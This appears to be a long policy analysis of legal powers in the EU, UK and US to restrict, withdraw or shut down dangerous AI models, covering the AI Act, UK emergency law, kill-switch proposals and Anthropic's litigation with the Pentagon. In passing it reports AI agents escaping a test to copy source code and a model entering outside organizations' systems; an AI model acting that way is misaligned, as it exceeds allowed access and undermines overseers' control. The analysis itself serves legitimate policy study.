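Regulators seem more worried about AI-assisted hacking than about AI trading. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, called the cyber risk from the most advanced models the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for attacks that disrupt several firms at once. Bailey also warned that G20 countries lack systems for managing the release of advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026).

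The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026 said that more capable agents and open-weight models were making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also said that financial firms were becoming more interconnected because they relied on the same technologies and providers. One successful attack on a shared supplier could therefore affect many banks.

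The emergency powers would help with some of the consequences of an attack. If brokers couldn't complete share trades, the SEC could extend their deadlines. If depositors panicked, the Fed could lend to solvent banks. But a loan can't restore a bank's records. If attackers had altered customers' balances, the bank might not be able to show what it owed or whether it was solvent, and the Fed could lend to it only if it was solvent.

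## EU powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model

Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. US agencies have no such express power over dangerous models. The Commission has been able to use its power since August 2, 2026, but the full procedure would probably take months, and the quickest way to get a model off the market has an uncertain legal basis.

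### Separate rules for models and for AI systems

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, from an AI system, which is a working product. ChatGPT is an AI system that runs on OpenAI's general-purpose models.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Systemic risk means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety and public security. Only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office.

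The rules for AI systems depend mainly on their use. The Act bans some uses, requires transparency for others, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring. National market-surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, were originally responsible for most of the enforcement.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved part of that job to the EU's AI Office. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If a French start-up builds a product on an OpenAI model, French authorities still supervise the product. National authorities also remain responsible for systems that help run critical infrastructure.

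Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over models. However, according to the European Commission, the Act won't apply until August 2027 to models already on the market before August 2, 2025.

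### The steps from an alert to a recall

The procedure can start with a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. A majority of the panel, or at least 31 experts, must agree to the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The AI Office can then use its other powers after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it can also act without an alert.

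The Commission can then request documents and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers, but sets no minimum time to respond.

The AI Office can also test the model itself under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. It must first consult the AI Board, and it can test only if the developer's information isn't enough to assess compliance or if the office is investigating systemic risk at EU level. In a systemic risk investigation, it can test without first requesting information from the developer.

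Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's access to a model can go much further than a customer's. It can include the weights, the source code, the computers hosting the model and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers were doing. An American agency would have to argue that laws about industrial supply or crime gave it most of these powers.

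*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures that are "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a developer to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

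Article 93 doesn't require a specific finding for a withdrawal or recall, so the Commission could argue that it can request either without evaluating the model. A developer would object that it makes no sense to require an evaluation before requesting a better filter but not before requesting the removal of the whole product. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, slightly supports the developer because it describes withdrawal as a way to enforce the Act's obligations. EU law also requires the Commission to choose the least restrictive measure that works. A court would probably expect evidence of a breach or a serious risk.

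### Whether a developer can refuse a request

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring an information request or denying access to a model.

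Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer could still decide to pay a fine and keep the model online. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but it doesn't clearly authorize them. It only describes how to set the amount. The Omnibus authorizes these payments for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, at up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of noncompliance. It also lets the office order the developer of such a system to comply.

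The power over a chatbot is therefore stronger than the power over the model behind it, but the AI Office can use it only if the chatbot breaks the rules for AI systems. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, so the office could act against a chatbot that does this. But a chatbot that explains how to break into a power company's network doesn't obviously violate any rule for systems that is already in force.

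### Interim measures and their legal basis

The Commission has also given itself the power to act before it finishes an investigation. Its implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says entered into force on August 10, lets it "order interim measures" against a developer, such as keeping a model off the market. To order them, the Commission must find that there is, at first sight, a breach of the AI Act and that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

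This is an order, and the Commission could issue it within days. The regulation sets no time limit on it.

But the AI Act never mentions interim measures against models. It lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and taking a product off the market falls under neither. EU legislators explicitly gave the Commission interim powers over online platforms in the Digital Services Act.

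The Commission's best precedent for imposing interim measures is *Camera Care v Commission*, a 1980 competition case. The law then in force didn't mention interim measures either, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could impose them because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. But that law let the Commission order companies to end a violation, whereas Article 93 only lets it make requests, and a court might be reluctant to find that the temporary power is stronger than the permanent one.

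The Court might well annul an interim order, but the order could still work in an emergency because a Commission decision is binding until a court suspends or annuls it. A developer would normally have to take the model down first and sue afterwards. If it refused, the Commission would have to fine it for the underlying breach, since Article 101 doesn't list defying an interim measure as a separate offense.

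The need for a breach of the rules may be a bigger obstacle. If a developer tests its model carefully and installs good safeguards, but attackers find a way around them, the model may be dangerous even though the developer has broken no rule. Under Article 93, the Commission could still ask the developer to reduce the risk, but only after an evaluation.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has used its power to request information, but there is no public sign that it has formally evaluated a model, requested a withdrawal, ordered an interim measure or imposed a fine. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple request", but Article 91, which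 covers models, makes no such exception.

After several incidents involving AI agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that had entered the systems of three outside organizations. It asked because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

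Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The Commission can point out that the duty to reduce systemic risk includes risks from a model's development. That argument is good if the unreleased model was a new version of one already on the market, but weaker if it was a separate research project. Either way, withdrawing an unreleased model would not stop its developer from testing it.

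Claude Mythos 5 raises a related problem because Anthropic first gave it only to selected partners. Under the Act, supplying a model for use in the EU counts as making it available, even if it is free, so supplying it to a few European partners could qualify. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. Civil society groups and researchers cited Mythos in an open letter urging EU leaders to support every step up to market removal and fines, but there is no public evidence that the AI Office has taken those later steps against the model.

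The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks aren't enough. This preference probably reflects limited staff as well as caution. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising models by 2030. The Omnibus now says the office must have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

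### How long a withdrawal would take

Suppose attackers are using a US developer's hosted model to learn how to break into European power companies' networks, and the developer thinks the Commission is exaggerating the danger. The Act sets few deadlines and nobody has completed the procedure, so the times below are estimates.

| Step | What the Commission needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (optional) | A majority of the scientific panel | A few days |
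| Information request | A need to assess compliance | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information or an investigation of systemic risk | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Request to withdraw | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | 1 to 3 weeks, including talks |
| Fine for refusing | Intent or negligence, after a hearing | Many months |
| Interim order | Urgency and an apparent breach | Days |

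The Commission would therefore need one to three months to reach a formal request for withdrawal. It might take two weeks if it skipped the information request, got access to the model immediately and had testers ready. Consulting the AI Board could also be difficult, because the Board met on November 18 and doesn't expect to meet again until early March. To consult it before then, the AI Office would have to do so in writing or call a special meeting.

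Recent experience suggests the longer estimates are more realistic. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still asking questions, although it had less reason to hurry once the break-in was over. Fines take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and first fined it in December 2025.

In an emergency, the Commission would probably phone the developer first. The developer might agree to restrict the model that day, particularly if it knew an interim order was likely. Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's promises to reduce systemic risk binding, so a quick informal deal could later have legal force.

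### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, who must answer the Commission's requests if the developer doesn't.

Article 93 works well against a large American developer, which has European offices, customers and revenue to lose, but badly against a company with no staff or assets in Europe. The Commission can fine such a company but may be unable to collect, and Article 93 doesn't let it order websites or cloud companies to block the model.

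The AI Office has somewhat more power over AI systems than over models. The Omnibus gave it certain powers from the EU's general product-safety law. Under those powers, if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, an authority can require an online service to remove content about the product. If the service refuses, the authority can have access to its site blocked. The office could use these powers against a foreign chatbot that it supervises, but only if there is a breach of the rules for AI systems.

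A withdrawal from the EU market also leaves the model online everywhere else. Criminals in Brazil could keep using it to attack a power company in Spain, and criminals in Spain could do the same by using software that hides their location. Asking the developer to fix the model could protect Europeans better than asking for its withdrawal, because developers usually run the same model worldwide and a new safeguard would probably reach every user.

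### What recall means for published weights

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" for AI systems but not for models. Recalling a system means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the developer, or aiming to stop people who already have it from using it. Withdrawing a system means trying to prevent anyone else in the supply chain from making it available. The same definitions presumably guide Article 93, but the Commission hasn't tested them.

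The developer of a hosted model can withdraw and recall it by turning off access. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from its own page, ask other websites to do the same, change the license for future users and warn people who have already downloaded the model. Because a recall is defined by what a measure aims to do, a developer that took all these steps could reasonably say it had complied, even if thousands of downloaded copies were still running.

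If criminals were using a downloaded Chinese model to attack several hospitals, an Article 93 request would reduce new downloads but would not affect the attack. An information request could be more useful, because the developer's internal test results might help the hospitals' security teams find a weakness.

### Alternatives in EU and national law

Several other European powers are faster or cover more than Article 93, but none is a general power to take a dangerous model offline.

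| Power | Trigger | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance | An AI system that endangers health, safety or rights and breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Covers systems, not models |
| Digital Services Act crisis mechanism | A serious threat to public security or health in much of the EU | Requiring the largest platforms to respond | The platform chooses the measures |
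| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | A crisis that badly disrupts trade within the EU | Priority orders and joint purchasing | No power to remove a model |
| National security and public order | Depends on the country | Possibly blocking a service | One country at a time, with court review |

*Article 79* of the EU AI Act requires a national authority to evaluate any AI system it suspects is dangerous. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system nationally. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object. Because the authority can set a much shorter deadline for the company, this process could be quicker than the one under Article 93.

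But the procedure covers only high-risk systems, banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules, according to the preamble as Springlex reproduces it. The high-risk requirements don't apply yet, and the AI Office now supervises the best-known chatbots.

The crisis mechanism in the Digital Services Act applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require a company to assess whether its service is making the crisis worse and to take proportionate measures for up to three months, extendable by another three. This could help if an AI tool built into a social network was spreading false evacuation orders, but it wouldn't cover a model that developers buy access to directly. In January 2026, the Commission used its ordinary powers under the Act to open an investigation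 into X over sexual images made with its Grok tool.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since May 2026. The EU adopted it after the COVID-19 pandemic, when member states closed borders and stopped exports of masks. The Council, where national ministers meet, can declare an emergency for up to six months and extend it. The Commission can then ask companies to prioritize orders for essential goods or services, and a company must agree or explain why not. This power is weaker than an American rated order, but it might help hospitals get replacement computers after an attack. The law is meant to keep goods and services moving, and it excludes energy products and financial services, so it is poorly suited to a failure of the power grid or a financial market.

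Member states remain responsible for their own national security under the EU treaties, and the AI Act doesn't change that, but their powers to act vary. In May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, the French government blocked TikTok there for two weeks without a specific law allowing it. France's highest administrative court ruled in April 2025 that a government could do this in exceptional circumstances, but only for a limited time and only if nothing milder would work. It found this block unlawful because the government had set no end date and hadn't made the block conditional on there being no alternative. New Caledonia is outside the EU, but a similar block in Paris would also have to comply with EU law. The Court of Justice has held since 2020 that citing national security doesn't by itself exempt a government from EU law when it imposes duties on private companies.

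The fastest European shutdown of a chatbot so far relied on privacy law. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and within about a day OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after making changes. The authority acted quickly because it had its own power to halt data processing and didn't need to evaluate the model. But it needed to suspect a privacy violation, so it couldn't use this power against a model that helps people attack a power grid but raises no privacy concerns.

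## UK emergency regulations and responders' duties in an AI incident

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and no British law expressly lets ministers withdraw a dangerous model. But under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, ministers can make temporary laws within hours, and those laws can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. In a serious emergency, ministers could probably use this power to make a developer in London suspend a model, but they could do much less about a model running in the United States.

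### Eight kinds of harm

The government began reviewing its emergency planning after a fuel crisis and severe floods in 2000 and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, according to *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, an official guide by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. These events had very different causes, and Parliament defined an emergency mostly by its effects. The definition covers an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

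An event threatens human welfare "only if" it involves, causes or may cause any of eight harms, which Torbay Council lists in full: loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of supplies (money, food, water, energy or fuel), communications, transport or health services. Ministers can add another kind of disruption only if both Houses of Parliament approve.

Whether an AI incident qualifies therefore depends on its effects on people and services. If criminals use a downloaded model to disable hospitals, they disrupt health services, whoever trained the model. A grid failure disrupts the supply of energy, even if every AI system involved worked as its owner intended. A crash in share prices doesn't necessarily qualify, because cash machines and card payments can keep working while investors lose heavily. Agents that escape from a test and copy a company's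 source code don't obviously cause any of the eight harms either.

If a hosted model is showing attackers how to break into power companies, ministers could use the words "threatens" and "may cause" to argue that an emergency exists before anyone attacks, because the model's availability already threatens the energy supply. American officials could not declare a significant cyber incident that early. British ministers would still need evidence that the threatened damage was serious.

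Parts 1 and 2 of the Act define an emergency slightly differently. Part 1, on local planning, covers a threat to "a place in the United Kingdom". Part 2, on emergency powers, requires a threat to the whole country, one of its four nations or an English region such as London. An attack on one town's hospital could therefore count as an emergency for the local council's planning but not for ministers who want to make regulations. Under both parts, the event itself can happen abroad.

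### Which organizations have to prepare

Part 1 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* divides the organizations that respond to emergencies into two categories. Category 1 responders include councils, police forces, fire and ambulance services, and many health service bodies. They must assess the risk of emergencies, plan for them, and arrange to warn and inform the public. They must also plan to keep their own services running, and councils must advise local businesses on how to do the same.

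Category 2 responders include electricity and gas networks, water companies, telephone networks, railways and airports. They must cooperate with the Category 1 responders and share information, but Part 1 doesn't require them to write emergency plans.

Neither category includes AI developers, cloud companies or data centers as such. A telephone company that also runs a data center is a Category 2 responder only because of its network. So although a hospital trust must plan for losing its computer systems, the Act doesn't require the cloud company that hosts them to help with the plan.

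Ministers can add organizations to either category by order, with Parliament's approval. The government is due to review the Act in 2027, and in 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* asked for people's views. Adding large data centers to Category 2 would make sense, since each has a fixed location and many local services may depend on it. AI developers are a worse fit because local responders plan for their own areas, and a company in California can't usefully work with all of them. It should probably deal with one national body.

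### How ministers make emergency regulations

The monarch normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, the prime minister, any secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations themselves, according to *Part 2 Emergency powers*. A delay is serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent or control that damage.

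Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that three conditions in section 21 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* are met:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need for them is urgent.

If another law already allows the same measure, ministers have to explain why they can't rely on it. Under section 21, it is enough that using the other law would risk serious delay, that there isn't time to find out whether it applies, or that it might not be effective enough. This is less strict than the Scottish Government's description of emergency powers as a last resort for when existing powers "prove insufficient".

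The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires the regulations to begin with a statement that describes the emergency. In it, the person making the regulations must also declare that their effect is proportionate and that they are compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

The regulations can ban travel, gatherings and other specified activities. They can also change existing acts of Parliament and let officials requisition or confiscate property with or without compensation.

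Ministers can't use the regulations to conscript anyone, ban strikes, or amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying the regulations is three months. Courts can strike down regulations that violate human rights, even those that amend an act of Parliament.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days. Ministers can then make new regulations, which also need Parliament's approval.

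### Why no government has used Part 2

There is no public record of any government making emergency regulations under Part 2. Ministers didn't use it in May 2017, when the WannaCry malware disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. They didn't use it for COVID-19 either. They based the first English lockdown on a 1984 public health law, and Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act within a week.

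Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that legal experts thought Covid-19 didn't qualify as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 because the government had known about it early enough. That reading seems doubtful, since section 21 requires the need for regulations to be urgent but doesn't require the emergency to be unforeseen. But a company could use the same argument against emergency regulations for an AI incident, because experts have been warning ministers about such incidents for years.

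Ministers also had a practical reason to avoid Part 2, which required Parliament to vote on regulations within a week of receiving them and ministers to make a new set every month. Regulations under the 1984 law could last for months and, in urgent cases, could be in force for 28 days before Parliament had to approve them.

A British government with a majority can also pass a new law very quickly. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament held a special sitting and passed a bill letting ministers direct steel companies, because the owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks seemed about to let its blast furnaces go cold. The bill became law the same day.

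In an AI crisis, a government might again prefer an act of Parliament passed in a day to emergency regulations. An act could last longer than 30 days, and courts can't strike one down for violating human rights. Part 2 would matter most if Parliament couldn't meet in time, for example if attackers were inside the grid's control systems on a Friday night.

### Ordering a developer in London to suspend a model

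Suppose attackers are using a London company's hosted model to break into British power networks, and the company refuses to take it offline. The energy supply is under threat across at least one region, and the need is urgent. The secretary of state could make regulations banning anyone from providing that model, with fines and up to three months in prison for disobeying.

Ministers would be in a much better legal position than American officials, because Part 2 lets them prohibit a "specified" activity, such as running a named model. They could also require the AI company to hand over its logs or test results, which might help the power companies find the intruders.

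The company's best objection would be that a narrower order would work. If it can block the attackers' accounts or add a filter within hours, shutting down the whole model may be out of proportion to the danger, especially if hospitals also use it. The company could also argue that ministers don't need regulations if it agrees to act voluntarily. Ministers would probably phone the company first, so they would use Part 2 mainly against a company that refused.

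The reach of emergency regulations also depends on where the model runs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company, Alphabet, has data centers in many countries. Regulations could stop the London staff from working on a model and British data centers from running it, but they might not force Alphabet to switch it off at a data center in Iowa.

### A model hosted in the United States

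Most of the leading hosted models come from American companies. The Act covers events abroad, so an incident at a data center in California can be an emergency in Britain. But ministers must state which parts of the United Kingdom their regulations apply to, and British courts presume that legislation doesn't govern what foreigners do abroad unless the wording is clear. Even if a court accepted a wider order, British officials couldn't enforce it in California.

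Within the UK, ministers could still use regulations to order the developer's British subsidiary to stop selling the model, tell internet providers to block access to it, and ban power companies and hospitals from connecting it to their systems. The ban on connections would be the most useful if the model was malfunctioning inside British organizations. None of these measures would stop foreign criminals from using the model to attack Britain, because they don't need a British internet connection to reach an American service.

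So Britain would have to ask the developer or the US government to restrict the model, though Washington might have no clear power to help. The developer would probably cooperate if the danger was obvious, because it has British customers and a reputation to protect.

Britain's dependence on American models also means that it could lose access to them. After the June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline, a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose access to AI and other technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). The committee asked ministers for an overall plan to make the country less dependent on foreign technology. That plan might bring more models within reach of British regulations, but it would take years.

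### Suspending networks and directing essential services

Before making regulations, ministers would have to consider two other powers, one of which was not yet law in late October 2026.

| Power | Trigger | Whom ministers can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | Phone and internet companies, through the regulator Ofcom |
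| Directions under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Threat to national security from a compromised computer system | Organizations the bill regulates, including large data centers |

Under section 132, a secretary of state can make Ofcom suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network or service. The secretary needs only reasonable grounds for believing this is necessary, and Parliament doesn't vote. The company can put its objections to Ofcom once the order is in force.

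A chatbot probably isn't a communications service in this sense, because its main purpose isn't to carry signals between people or machines. Ministers therefore couldn't use section 132 to suspend the model. They could try to stop internet providers from carrying traffic to it, but people could get around the block with software that hides their location. Cutting off a whole network would be more effective but far more harmful, because it would also stop calls to the emergency services.

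The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would update the country's rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services. Ministers introduced it in the House of Commons in November 2025, and it reached the House of Lords on June 17, 2026, according to UK Parliament. The bill would extend the rules to data centers above a certain size and cover companies that provide regulated services in the UK even if they are based abroad, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

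Clause 43 would let a minister direct a regulated organization to take specific steps, such as isolating a system that attackers have entered. A minister could use it to order a power company or hospital to disconnect a compromised AI tool. It is less clear that a minister could use it to make a data center stop running a customer's model when the damage was happening elsewhere.

The bill may not cover AI developers, though it does regulate cloud services, and a company that rents out access to a model over the internet is arguably providing one. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment, listed by UK Parliament, that would add "an AI product or service" to the definition of a regulated digital service. They wanted to find out whether the government thought the definition already included these.

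Parliament would have less control over these directions than over emergency regulations. In February 2026 a minister assured MPs that Parliament would be able to scrutinize directions even if some of the text had to stay secret for national security. According to a more cautious letter on February 19, ministers would normally give Parliament copies but could use other forms of scrutiny if national security prevented this (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026).

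### Proposals for a shutdown power

*Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP, would let ministers give themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or the AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended test for using these powers as a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security.

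By September, Clement-Jones was pursuing a similar amendment in the Lords. He called the power a "vital safety net", as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The campaign group ControlAI backed both politicians' efforts, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

Sobel's wording has two weaknesses. It only allows later regulations to create the shutdown power, so ministers would have nothing to use until they wrote those regulations. It also depends on data centers, which makes it hard to use against a model hosted abroad. Its advantage over Part 2 is that data centers could work out in advance how to shut down one model without cutting off a hospital whose systems run in the same building, and officials could practice giving the order.

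In September 2025, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued more broadly that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted in Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). According to TIME, the think tank wanted officials to be able to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

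That overstates the problem once a serious emergency has begun, because ministers could probably use Part 2 to do both things to a company in Britain. The think tank's argument is stronger for the period before that. Ministers can't use Part 2 until they are satisfied that an emergency exists or is imminent, and the evidence of an AI emergency may be in the developer's own logs. A permanent power to demand information would help ministers find out in time.

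The government has moved towards getting information rather than shutting models down. On October 12, 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also said that ministers were considering changing the bill so that organizations would report near misses and the government could learn from AI incidents. He did not propose a shutdown power. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models before release. A developer or the US government could presumably end that access, since Narayan described weeks of talks with them to "retain" it.

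A week later the government proposed an amendment to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

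The wording may well be too broad, but the power would be harder to use than Smith's headline suggests. A British inspector can't force open a server room in California. In practice the government would have to threaten a company's British business, so it would have little leverage over a developer with no business in Britain. The European Commission has the same problem with developers that do no business in the EU.

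## How courts have treated emergency measures against AI companies

A company that thinks an emergency measure is unlawful can obey it and sue. Anthropic did this in March 2026, after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for its speech, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the same designation under a different law. No court has ruled on an order to take a model offline, because the Commerce Department lifted its June export controls before a judge could decide whether they were lawful.

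A supply-chain-risk designation is a US finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Officials use it to exclude the supplier from federal contracts. It doesn't stop the supplier from selling to the public, so it would be of little use against a model that was helping criminals.

### Two laws and two courts

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's contract terms on February 26, a day before Hegseth's deadline. The next afternoon, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4.

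The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law behind the DeepSeek order, grants a similar power in section 4713 of Title 41. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days to challenge a designation under the 2018 law and must do so in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

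| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Early ruling | Suspended all three on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on nearly every claim, August 27 | For the government, two to one, September 25 |
| Appeals | The government appealed the March ruling, and both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

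In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California resolved the California case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). As of mid-November, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

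As long as both rulings stand, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but most other agencies can't enforce Trump's ban.

### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

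Officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Under Secretary Emil Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

The government argued that it was reacting to Anthropic's contract terms, not its opinions. Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic had imposed usage restrictions for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

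Governments have more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's, because they need suppliers they can work with. But Lin found that a ban covering every agency, combined with a boycott by defense contractors, went far beyond choosing a supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's majority found no constitutional violation. What officials wrote at the time makes Lin's reasoning on this point more persuasive, but few companies will have evidence this good. Lutnick's June letter about Fable 5 cited foreign military intelligence and didn't mention Anthropic's opinions. Anthropic could have pointed to Hegseth's public celebration of that order, but Hegseth didn't issue it.

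### Notice before the measure takes effect

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away a legal right. No company has a right to a particular government contract, but Lin held that Anthropic had a right to compete for contracts. She also held that officials had taken that right away while damaging the company's reputation.

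She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a "Chinese military company". The court held that, without a specific reason for urgency, the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before listing it.

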